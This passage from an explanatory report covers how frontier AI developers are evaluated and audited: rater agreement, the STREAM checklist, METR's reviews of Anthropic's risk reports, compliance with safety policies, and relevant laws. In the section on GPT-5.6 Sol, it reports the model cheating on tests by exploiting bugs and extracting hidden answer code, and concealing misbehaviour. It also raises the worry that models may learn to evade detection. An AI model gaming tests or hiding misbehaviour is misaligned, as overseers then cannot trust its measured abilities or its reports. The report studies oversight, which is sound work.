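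| | Second analyst: met | Second analyst: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst: met | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| First analyst: unmet | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 11 | 12 | 23 |

They agree on 17 of the 23 criteria, or 74%. However, two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. A statistic called *Cohen's kappa* allows for this. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains, it is the proportion of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved:

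κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each analyst says "met". The first says it for 13 of the 23 criteria and the second for 11. If their judgements were unrelated, both would say "met" 27% of the time (13/23 × 11/23) and both would say "unmet" 23% of the time (10/23 × 12/23), so they would agree about 50% of the time. Their observed agreement is 0.74, which gives a kappa of (0.74 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or about 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce, so these analysts achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

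The two analysts disagree about six criteria, but the first would give the report 13 out of 23 and the second 11. The totals would differ by only two points because four of the disagreements raise the first analyst's total and two lower it.

If real scorers differed this much, a gap of two criteria between companies could be entirely due to who did the scoring. The seven-point difference between the o3 and Opus 4 tests would then mean very little. The gap between those tests and Gemini's best test, which met only five criteria, would be harder to explain this way.

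#### Why kappa needs the ratings beside it

Kappa is imprecise with only 23 criteria. If we treat the criteria as a random sample, a rough 95% range for the example is 0.12 to 0.84, which spans poor to excellent agreement.

In *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of methods for governing AI, two raters scored seven mechanisms on a four-point scale. They agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two. The paper reports that changing a single rating would have moved kappa by about 0.13. Kappa was 0.74 when one-point differences counted as less serious than larger ones, and 0.53 when all differences counted the same.

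STREAM has three grades, so scorers who use it face the same choice. A split between "partly met" and "fully met" is surely less serious than one between "unmet" and "fully met". Scorers should choose the method, like a threshold, before they see the results, as the raters in *Beyond Training* did.

Kappa can also be low when scorers nearly always agree. Suppose the two analysts score a sparse report on 19 applicable criteria. Both say "unmet" on 15 and "met" on one. They disagree on the other three, where the first analyst says "met" once and the second says it twice. They agree 84% of the time, more than before, but kappa falls to 0.31. Because both say "unmet" so often, chance alone would produce 77% agreement.

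In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), AI models judging whether research plans were free of ethical problems agreed more than 90% of the time, but kappa was below 0.25 because almost all the plans were sound. If every rating is the same, kappa can't be calculated. Scorers should therefore publish the full table of ratings as well as kappa.

A high kappa also applies only to the task the raters performed. Reuel and colleagues report values between 0.865 and 0.895 for two reviewers sorting 730 recommendations from earlier papers into categories. These values don't show that two people would agree equally well when grading a model report. Scorers who agree may also share the same misreading of a vague criterion. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that no agreement measure can make an ambiguous rubric reliable.

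### When different organisations grade the same companies

Organisations can also reach different rankings because they grade different things. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how companies manage risk. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, another project that rates AI companies, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

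Stelling and colleagues explain that they counted only explicit commitments in the frameworks, while other raters also considered research and model cards. The two sets of raters could therefore rank companies differently even if they agreed on every fact. Meta's framework had more detailed commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release than Google DeepMind's, which relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

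The one-point lead is also too small to mean much. On SaferAI's scale, a criterion earns 25% if it is partially addressed and 50% if it is moderately addressed, and Stelling and colleagues admit that the boundary isn't always sharp. If all 65 criteria counted equally, moving one across that boundary would change the total by about 0.4 points, so three such changes would be enough to reverse the order.

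Stelling and colleagues scored in a way that makes independent disagreement hard to measure. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored the rest, and two more then reviewed all the scores. Seeing a colleague's score may influence a reviewer, so the reviewers probably raised fewer disagreements than if they had scored the frameworks themselves. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third.

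The Future of Life Institute averages its reviewers' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. A B+ and a D+ would average to a C+, the same as two C+ grades. Readers can't tell whether the three leading companies received the same grade from a panel that agreed or one that was sharply divided.

The Future of Life Institute's earlier table, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), partly supports the STREAM scores. It rates the detail of the chemical and biological results as "high" for Claude Opus 4 and "moderate" for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which matches Reed and colleagues' order. But it lists both human and AI baselines for Gemini's results, whereas Reed and colleagues found no comparison with human experts on the benchmarks they examined. The two sources may refer to different tests.

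A reader can resolve a conflict like this only if the scorers show which passage they relied on. Reed and colleagues published their rationales alongside their paper. Stelling and colleagues gave more detail, with quotations, reasoning and suggested improvements for all 780 combinations of company and criterion. They also published the weights, so anyone who disagrees with a score can change it and recalculate the total.

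## Why is it hard to agree on what the checklist should contain?

Even people who want stricter checks on developers disagree about which criteria belong on the checklist, and some of them doubt that a checklist is the right tool. Scorers can settle many disputes about whether a report meets a criterion by publishing their evidence, but this doesn't settle whether the criterion should be on the list.

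### The main positions

McCaslin and colleagues argue for detailed, fixed items. Developers already publish test results in the style of scientific papers and cite them to support safety claims, but they often leave out basic details of method. Readers can easily overlook an omission unless a list shows them what to expect, and they can't compare two reports that cover different things. A list may also save developers work, since several teams often run and review the tests under intense time pressure. Medicine had similar problems with reports of clinical trials and benefited from a common checklist, the CONSORT guidelines.

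In a letter to NIST, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) compared general-purpose AI with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The program takes one kind of input and gives a narrow range of outputs, so its testers know roughly what could go wrong. Nobody can list the abilities and risks of a general-purpose model so confidently in advance. The Forum concluded that these models need separate guidance, and it supports international standards for them. But the difficulty of predicting what a model might do is also the best argument for relying on expert judgement while the science is young, because the people who know the model best need freedom to weigh whatever evidence they find.

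In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper for RAND, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed a standing body for the European Union that would revise evaluation standards as the science changes. They want evaluations to have internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and *portability*, which means that another organisation can easily run the same test on its own equipment. They warn that rigid standards could do harm in a field that changes so quickly, so a vetted group of independent researchers would maintain and update them. The group could replace a rule about how to prompt a model, which may be obsolete in a year, while keeping aims such as reproducibility, which will probably still matter in five.

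Brundage and colleagues want to give auditors more freedom by having them follow a standard process but define their own measures and criteria, and change the scope of an audit as problems emerge. Auditors could then pursue problems that nobody thought to put on a checklist. However, they may apply different criteria to different companies, which makes their findings hard to compare and gives each company a reason to look for a more lenient auditor.

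### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A reviewer can also judge the developer's whole argument without using a checklist. METR published five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, according to its *Updates*. All five concern risk reports in which Anthropic argues for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are.

The most instructive example is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February 2026 report. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of the company's entry-level researchers, so the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low. The model had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

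METR picked out five claims that supported the argument. For each one, it considered whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed with the claim. It also graded each problem by its effect. A "significant" issue casts real doubt on a claim without changing the main conclusion, while a "critical" one would make METR disagree with that conclusion.

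Several of the problems concerned the survey. On the most important question, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, the lowest probability employees could choose was "<50% chance". If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them expected it. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, which may have influenced those answers.

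Five employees at first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's original review treated this as a significant issue. METR removed the issue from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

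METR also found a gap in the logic. A model that can't replace researchers completely could still speed up AI development enormously by running all the experiments while people choose the direction. This gap soon mattered, because in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

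METR agreed with the February report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. A checklist score would not easily show that a conclusion was correct but poorly argued. A checklist could have prompted Anthropic to disclose the survey's size and wording, but an assessor would still have had to notice that the conclusion didn't follow from the evidence.

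This kind of review is slow and depends heavily on the reviewer. METR began work on 6 March and published on 8 May, three months after Anthropic released the model. It did not closely investigate whether AI research is a good early indicator for other fields, because it lacked expertise in subjects such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Reviews also vary in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) "relatively lightweight" because they used only Anthropic's internal version of the report.

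A reviewer can combine the two approaches. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it had OpenAI complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. OpenAI supplied facts that METR could not observe, and METR then judged what they meant.

### Is measurement mature enough for fixed rules?

Paskov and colleagues note that evaluators have obtained substantially different results by changing the wording of questions or the structure of a test. They also cite a researcher who found that, even with both held constant, scores on a set of difficult science questions varied noticeably over ten runs. A standard that fixed the method too early could make everyone repeat the same mistake.

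McCaslin and colleagues avoid much of this problem by standardising what developers report and letting them choose the tests. Readers need to know the number of runs even more when scores vary between them. The team also started with chemistry and biology because experts seem to agree more about which levels of ability are dangerous there than in many other fields. But two results reported under the same rules still aren't comparable if the evaluators scored them differently.

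#### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task prohibited. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

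METR calculated the result in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model might have solved some of these tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No results remain for several informative long tasks |
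| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Finding a leaked answer is different from doing the work |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, even though the model behaved the same way in each case.

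As a simplified example, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three of six) if the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating. A time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so tasks of this length are beyond the horizon under the first rule, within it under the second and exactly on it under the third.

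Each rule has a reasonable defence. An evaluator testing whether the model can do honest engineering work should not give credit for a stolen answer. In a test of hacking ability, an unexpected exploit may be what worries the developer. Discarding the attempts can distort the result if models cheat most on the tasks they find hardest, even though it seems neutral.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Supporters of expert judgement can point out that METR reached a useful conclusion after its measurement failed, though those who favour detailed reporting can reply that readers would not have known about the failure if METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure.

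STREAM has no separate criterion for cheating, though a developer must describe its scoring method. A new criterion could require every evaluator to score cheating by the same rule, but METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task also affect how often a model cheats, so the scores would still not be fully comparable. A better criterion would require evaluators to choose a main rule beforehand and publish the results under the other rules too, so that readers could see whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

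Uncertainty can matter just as much when a developer has already published a threshold. Anthropic's policy sets one at the point where AI doubles the pace of the company's progress. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best estimate for October 2026 was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, while the company had said it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view and had not seen the unredacted report.

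### Do fixed items invite gaming and box-ticking?

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" and want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming. Developers have already gamed general benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues cite research on companies that tested several variants of a model to get a better score, or compared their models with competitors' outdated results. A company that used outdated results would still satisfy a checklist item that only required a comparison.

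McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, as an example of a company misleading the public about safety. The cars' software recognised the official test and reduced pollution while the test was running. Volkswagen could do this because it knew the test procedure in advance, so the example is also a reason not to rely only on fixed tests.

Criteria for reporting are harder to cheat in this way. A developer that has to disclose how many questions it used can only disclose the number, leave it out or lie, and an auditor with the logs can detect a lie. The greater danger is that developers will do the easy items first. Every STREAM criterion carries the same weight, so a developer earns as much credit for stating how long its staff had to interpret the results as for stating which results would show a dangerous ability. It could raise its total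 considerably without disclosing anything that might embarrass it. Readers can guard against this by checking the individual grades for the criteria that matter most to them.

An auditor who chooses new criteria for every case is harder to game, but an honest developer can't prepare for secret criteria, and the public can't judge whether they were fair. The auditor could pre-register the criteria with a third party and publish them after the test, which would also keep the developer from training a model to meet them. Each set of criteria would work only once, so auditors would need money and staff to keep writing new ones.

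### What if the list leaves out a new risk?

A checklist usually covers the dangers that its writers already know about. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o gave accurate results, but none of the tests that the company used in its release decisions checked for flattery. McCaslin and colleagues think they could extend STREAM fairly easily to fields such as cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Extending it would help with dangers that experts have recognised but STREAM does not yet cover, but much less with dangers that nobody has thought of.

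The meaning of a result can also change while the checklist item stays the same. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, which gave METR some reassurance because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. But METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A checklist that gave credit for fewer incidents would count this as an improvement. METR thinks that evaluators can't determine whether models are behaving better or hiding misbehaviour with ordinary pre-release tests, and that they need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

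People who review whole arguments are better placed to notice a missing possibility, as METR did with partial automation. But they start from the claims the developer chose to make. METR could point out a weakness in Anthropic's section on automated research because Anthropic had written that section. METR might not have raised a danger that Anthropic had left out altogether.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a middle course in which auditors cover four broad categories: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The categories could stay the same for years while auditors changed the tests within them. A checklist could also have an open item in which an auditor names the most serious risk that the listed tests don't cover and explains whether it affects the conclusion. The answers would be hard to compare across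 companies, and an unimaginative auditor might write nothing useful, but a worried auditor would have a place to object.

### How much can developers disclose?

Developers withhold details mainly because some would help an attacker and others are trade secrets. Attestations and redacted example questions deal fairly well with the first problem, since readers can usually judge a test without the dangerous details.

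Trade secrets caused more trouble in November 2026, after four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could include METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This can be a safety reason, since faster progress by competitors could make AI more dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed.

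Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". The redactions particularly frustrated critics who already doubted that METR could act as a check on Anthropic while relying on its cooperation. According to 80,000 Hours, METR admits that readers must depend on its judgement much more than is ideal.

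An attestation helps less here than it does for a dangerous test question. An outsider can confirm a simple fact, such as which safeguards were active, without showing readers the proof. But much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Developers and auditors could make such a table a standard item, so readers would at least know which conclusions depend on evidence they can't see.

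More people could also see the full version. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish a redacted report and give the complete one to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. A second auditor with the same access could also check the interpretation. Each additional reader increases the risk of a leak, and evaluators are already targets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts access to the most sensitive. It still reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, but believes nobody obtained sensitive information.

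Developers can also control which conclusions an outside evaluator publishes. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A checklist should therefore include who could veto or edit the findings, whether or not anyone did.

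### Who should decide?

A small group of experts can write a checklist quickly. STREAM was written by eight people, who consulted outside experts but didn't need anyone's permission to publish. The experts from frontier AI companies knew which details would be dangerous or expensive to disclose. But the eight also chose whom to consult and which comments to accept. Two of them worked for METR and two for SecureBio, both of which run evaluations. Their experience probably improved the criteria, but their role in writing them also gave these organisations influence over the standard for reporting their own kind of work.

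The choice of experts matters more when they decide which risks deserve a checklist. Mother Jones describes AI safety as a small world dominated by non-profits that mainly fear existential risks. People more worried about other harms, such as addiction, might accept STREAM's advice on reporting a biology test but still object to the same group setting everyone's priorities.

Public bodies can consult more widely, but they take longer. The International Network needed about seven months after its San Diego meeting to publish its fuller guidance. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The Frontier Model Forum wants NIST to take its work to the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, which would involve more countries and require more agreement. Large companies may also find it easier than small non-profits to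 send staff to a long series of meetings.

The heavier the penalties tied to a checklist, the more it needs formal approval from people who answer to the public. A company can ignore a poor STREAM score, but Paskov and colleagues note that under the European Union's AI Act, evaluation results could lead the AI Office to demand safeguards, withdraw a model from the market or impose fines. They would therefore place their taskforce within one of two bodies created by the Act, the Scientific Panel of independent experts or the Advisory Forum. The Advisory Forum includes the European standards organisation CEN, which already cooperates with ISO.

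Brundage and colleagues propose an overseer of auditors that is meant to combine speed with legitimacy. A non-profit would write the standards at the pace of the private sector, and governments would give final approval. If each approval took a year, most of the speed would be lost, so it would help to reserve government approval for requirements that rarely change. For example, governments could require evaluators to disclose their rule for scoring cheating and show the results under alternative rules, while the non-profit's experts updated the definition of cheating whenever models found a new way to cheat.

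## When has a developer complied?

People can disagree about whether a developer has complied with a requirement because they mean different things by compliance. Suppose a law says that a developer must test a model for dangerous biological abilities before release. A developer that runs one short test the evening before the launch has complied with the *letter* of the law but has not served its *purpose*, which was to learn about these abilities while the release could still change. If the developer committed in its own safety framework to finishing such tests four weeks before a release, it has also broken its *policy*, unless it rewrote the policy first.

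*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which assess whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework, as the company applies it, is enough to control the risk. A developer that promises very little can easily pass a compliance review, so an auditor who reports that a developer "complied" should always state what it complied with.

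### Turning a promise into something to check

By May 2025, 12 companies had published safety frameworks, and two of them, Anthropic and G42, had committed to commission outside compliance reviews. Many promises in these frameworks are hard to break. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions, which would be true even if it consulted no one. They would replace it with a commitment that states under what conditions the company must seek such input.

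Whether a developer has kept a commitment can depend on which of three ways is used to assess it. Suppose a developer has promised to seek internal and external feedback on its report about a model's capabilities. Its staff discuss the report and email a copy to one outside expert the day before release, but the expert doesn't reply.

| Method | How it works | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Direct grading | The reviewer grades the commitment as the company wrote it | Compliant, since the developer asked for feedback |
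| Control framework | The company turns the commitment into specific *controls*, such as a procedure or a technical measure, and the reviewer tests a random set of them | Depends on whether a control sets a deadline or a number of experts |
| Process maturity framework | The reviewer grades the process on five levels and compares it with a target, often level three | Probably below target, since nobody has defined the process |

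Direct grading is cheap and outsiders can follow it easily, but it leaves the most to interpretation. Controls are common in finance and technology, and when one fails, the company can see what to fix. But they cost more to set up and can be too rigid when a new risk appears. Maturity frameworks are also expensive, and companies rarely use them to check compliance.

Homewood and colleagues suggest a control framework for every company that wants more than a minimal review. But a company can implement every control and still miss the objective. In their example, the objective is to keep a model's *safety case* (the argument that it is safe enough to use) accurate after release. The five controls include two named monitors, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. If everyone at those meetings overlooked a new tool, the company would satisfy all five controls even though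 its safety case was wrong. A reviewer can guard against this by also checking a few claims from the safety case against the system in use. The company, or a firm it hires, writes the controls before the review begins, so the reviewer should be free to say that they are too weak.

A reviewer who sees only organisation charts, board minutes and public statements can learn how a company intends to manage safety, but needs internal reports, staff interviews, evaluation results and system logs to find out what it actually does. Homewood and colleagues include a "minimalist" option in which an accounting firm reads only the high-level documents, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't delay any release to wait for the findings. They offer this as an affordable start, but outsiders would learn almost nothing about compliance from it. In their most comprehensive option, accountants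 and subject experts carry out a review every 12 months using all of the sources above, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

When a company can block publication of reviews, readers can't tell whether it has withheld unfavourable ones, which makes the published reviews harder to interpret. Anthropic had the right to block Jurkovic and colleagues' October 2026 review of its report on misalignment risks, though it redacted nothing.

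Employees may hold back information from a reviewer because they fear retaliation or don't want to reduce the value of the company. Homewood and colleagues add that if a review shows a company knew about a possible harm and did not respond properly, the review could be used in court as evidence of negligence. Anonymous surveys and whistleblower protection help with the first problem but not with this legal risk.

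### When the developer rewrites the policy

A compliance review needs a fixed policy to check against, but developers can change their policies at any time. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4), a set of stricter requirements, by the time its models reached ASL-3. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force did not define ASL-4 as promised.

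Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It also pointed out that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. That policy lacked the more detailed "warning sign evaluations" that the original promise had also included. A reviewer would have found a broken promise when checking against the 2023 text but not the 2025 text. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up document linked from its page of past versions, but not in the main summary.

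Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force from 24 February 2026, went further. It relies on a public roadmap of safety goals and on regular risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. There is a serious argument for this, since a pause by one company could hand the lead to a less careful one. But it also means that continuing to develop a model without adequate safeguards could break the old policy and comply with the new one.

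Anthropic kept revising the policy after that. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. If its conclusions differ from those in the February report, readers have to check whether the models or the thresholds changed.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals that Anthropic has completed or substantially changed, so a reviewer can compare them with the results. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method of finding ways past Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match everything found by the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find such weaknesses. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. The test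 it describes used bounties on its filters against biological weapons, so a reviewer would want to know how Anthropic established the same result for chemical weapons.

When a developer changes its policy over time, a reviewer can judge each action against the version in force that day, then report whether the verdict would have been different under the previous version. The developer can still revise its policy, but readers can see when an action complied only because of a revision.

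### What the laws require

A law can turn a company's own policy into an obligation. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They can still change the framework, but if the change is material, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore drop a pledge to pause, but would have to explain the decision publicly.

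| Rule | What it requires of evaluations or audits | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement by the European Commission from 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers who sign must also use qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions if a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or if they can't find an evaluator | Published July 2025; voluntary |
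| California's SB 53 | Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, and state how far outside evaluators were involved | 1 January 2026 |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | SB 813 deals with standards for verification organisations, and AB 1405 with a register of evaluators | Passed September 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
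| White House Accord | Six companies pledged to have internal controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary |

These rules differ most in how much they leave to judgement. A developer can comply with SB 53's disclosure rule by stating that no outside evaluator was involved. Anyone can check that the statement was made, but making it does nothing to improve the evaluation. The European requirement to use state-of-the-art methods serves the purpose of testing more directly, and it becomes stricter as the science improves. But an auditor has to decide what the state of the art was on the day of the test, and advice on a benchmark can change within months, as it did for SWE-bench Pro.

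The Accord has no legal force, so a signatory that appointed a weak auditor would face only criticism. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, some American legislators have proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing "or required" to hold it back. According to Mathur's summary in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he proposes that companies assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, that government agencies or licensed organisations carry out mandatory tests, and that regulators be able to block both public releases and internal use. These proposals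 go further than the rules in the table, none of which gives an outside evaluator a say before internal use begins.

### Two earlier audit laws

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of hiring software since 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 of the required notices to job applicants.

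So 4.6% of the employers had posted an audit, but the other 95.4% didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool. The law also covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that thinks its recruiters make the real decisions can choose not to publish an audit, and an outsider can't tell this apart from a violation. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*.

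Officials can disagree widely about how many companies have broken the law. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that city staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish an audit that shows a large gap between groups and keep using the tool.

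AI laws can repeat the first problem if they let a developer decide whether they apply. A rule that requires a new evaluation after a "material" change would depend on the developer's view of what is material. The rule could require the developer to publish a short statement whenever it decides that a change is *not* material. This would take little work and give an auditor something to check.

The European Union's Digital Services Act is clearer about who must be audited. It requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor's conclusion must be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Compliance is hard to judge because the Act requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they create, for instance to elections,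 but does not say how much is enough.

The auditors therefore had to interpret these words before they could check anything. The audit rules require each platform to hand over any benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, which gives the auditor a starting point but also lets the platform suggest the standard. Two auditors could look at the same measures and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. The European AI Act's requirement for "state-of-the-art" evaluations could cause the same problem, and the Code of Practice reduces it by specifying some of what regulators expect, such as the 20 business days for evaluators.

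Under the Act, a platform that receives recommendations has a month to report how it will carry them out or to justify not doing so. OpenAI followed only some of METR's recommendations on gpt-oss. A similar rule for model evaluations would make the reasons for such choices easier to compare.

### Has AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's research?

In autumn 2026, people who had read some of the same evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for a doubling of progress due to AI. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development, by the time it reaches that threshold. A reviewer would therefore need to establish when Anthropic crossed the threshold and whether these safeguards were ready by then.

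Anthropic's statements changed considerably over three months. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and thezvi recalls the estimate in Anthropic's September system card. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's two November documents. The table also includes METR's estimate.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on a twofold speed-up |
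|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Research is much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of that report | Best estimate just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, though exceeding 2 "seems plausible" |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | A speed-up of at least 1.5 times, but no sustained doubling due to AI |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Progress about twice as fast in October, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |
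| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, but the assessment is "uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic's amended share prospectus | Anthropic has "met this threshold", judging by its rate of progress and the models it expects |

Zinner points out that the last two documents can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The two versions of the August report are harder to reconcile. The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out the doubt about it. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR also concluded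 the public report understated the acceleration overall. The public sentence was defensible, but it made the speed-up seem further from the threshold than the private version did.

#### What METR measured

METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Three unreleased models contributed to this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their training dates as July to October, so outsiders who followed only public releases would have missed them.

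That interval allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the figure was 1.4 when METR included all developers' models. METR suggested that the figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier results may have been too low or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

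The measured speed-up also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was slow for Anthropic, and this could exaggerate the later increase. A threshold defined as a doubling needs a fixed starting period. If Anthropic compared each year with the one before, and progress stayed at its new faster rate, the measured speed-up would fall from two to one within a year.

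An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't show whether the pace has doubled. As with the 33-question test, the verdict depends on which mistake the policy is meant to avoid. A threshold meant as an early warning should probably count as crossed unless the developer can show otherwise, since the extra safeguards are useful even if they come a little early.

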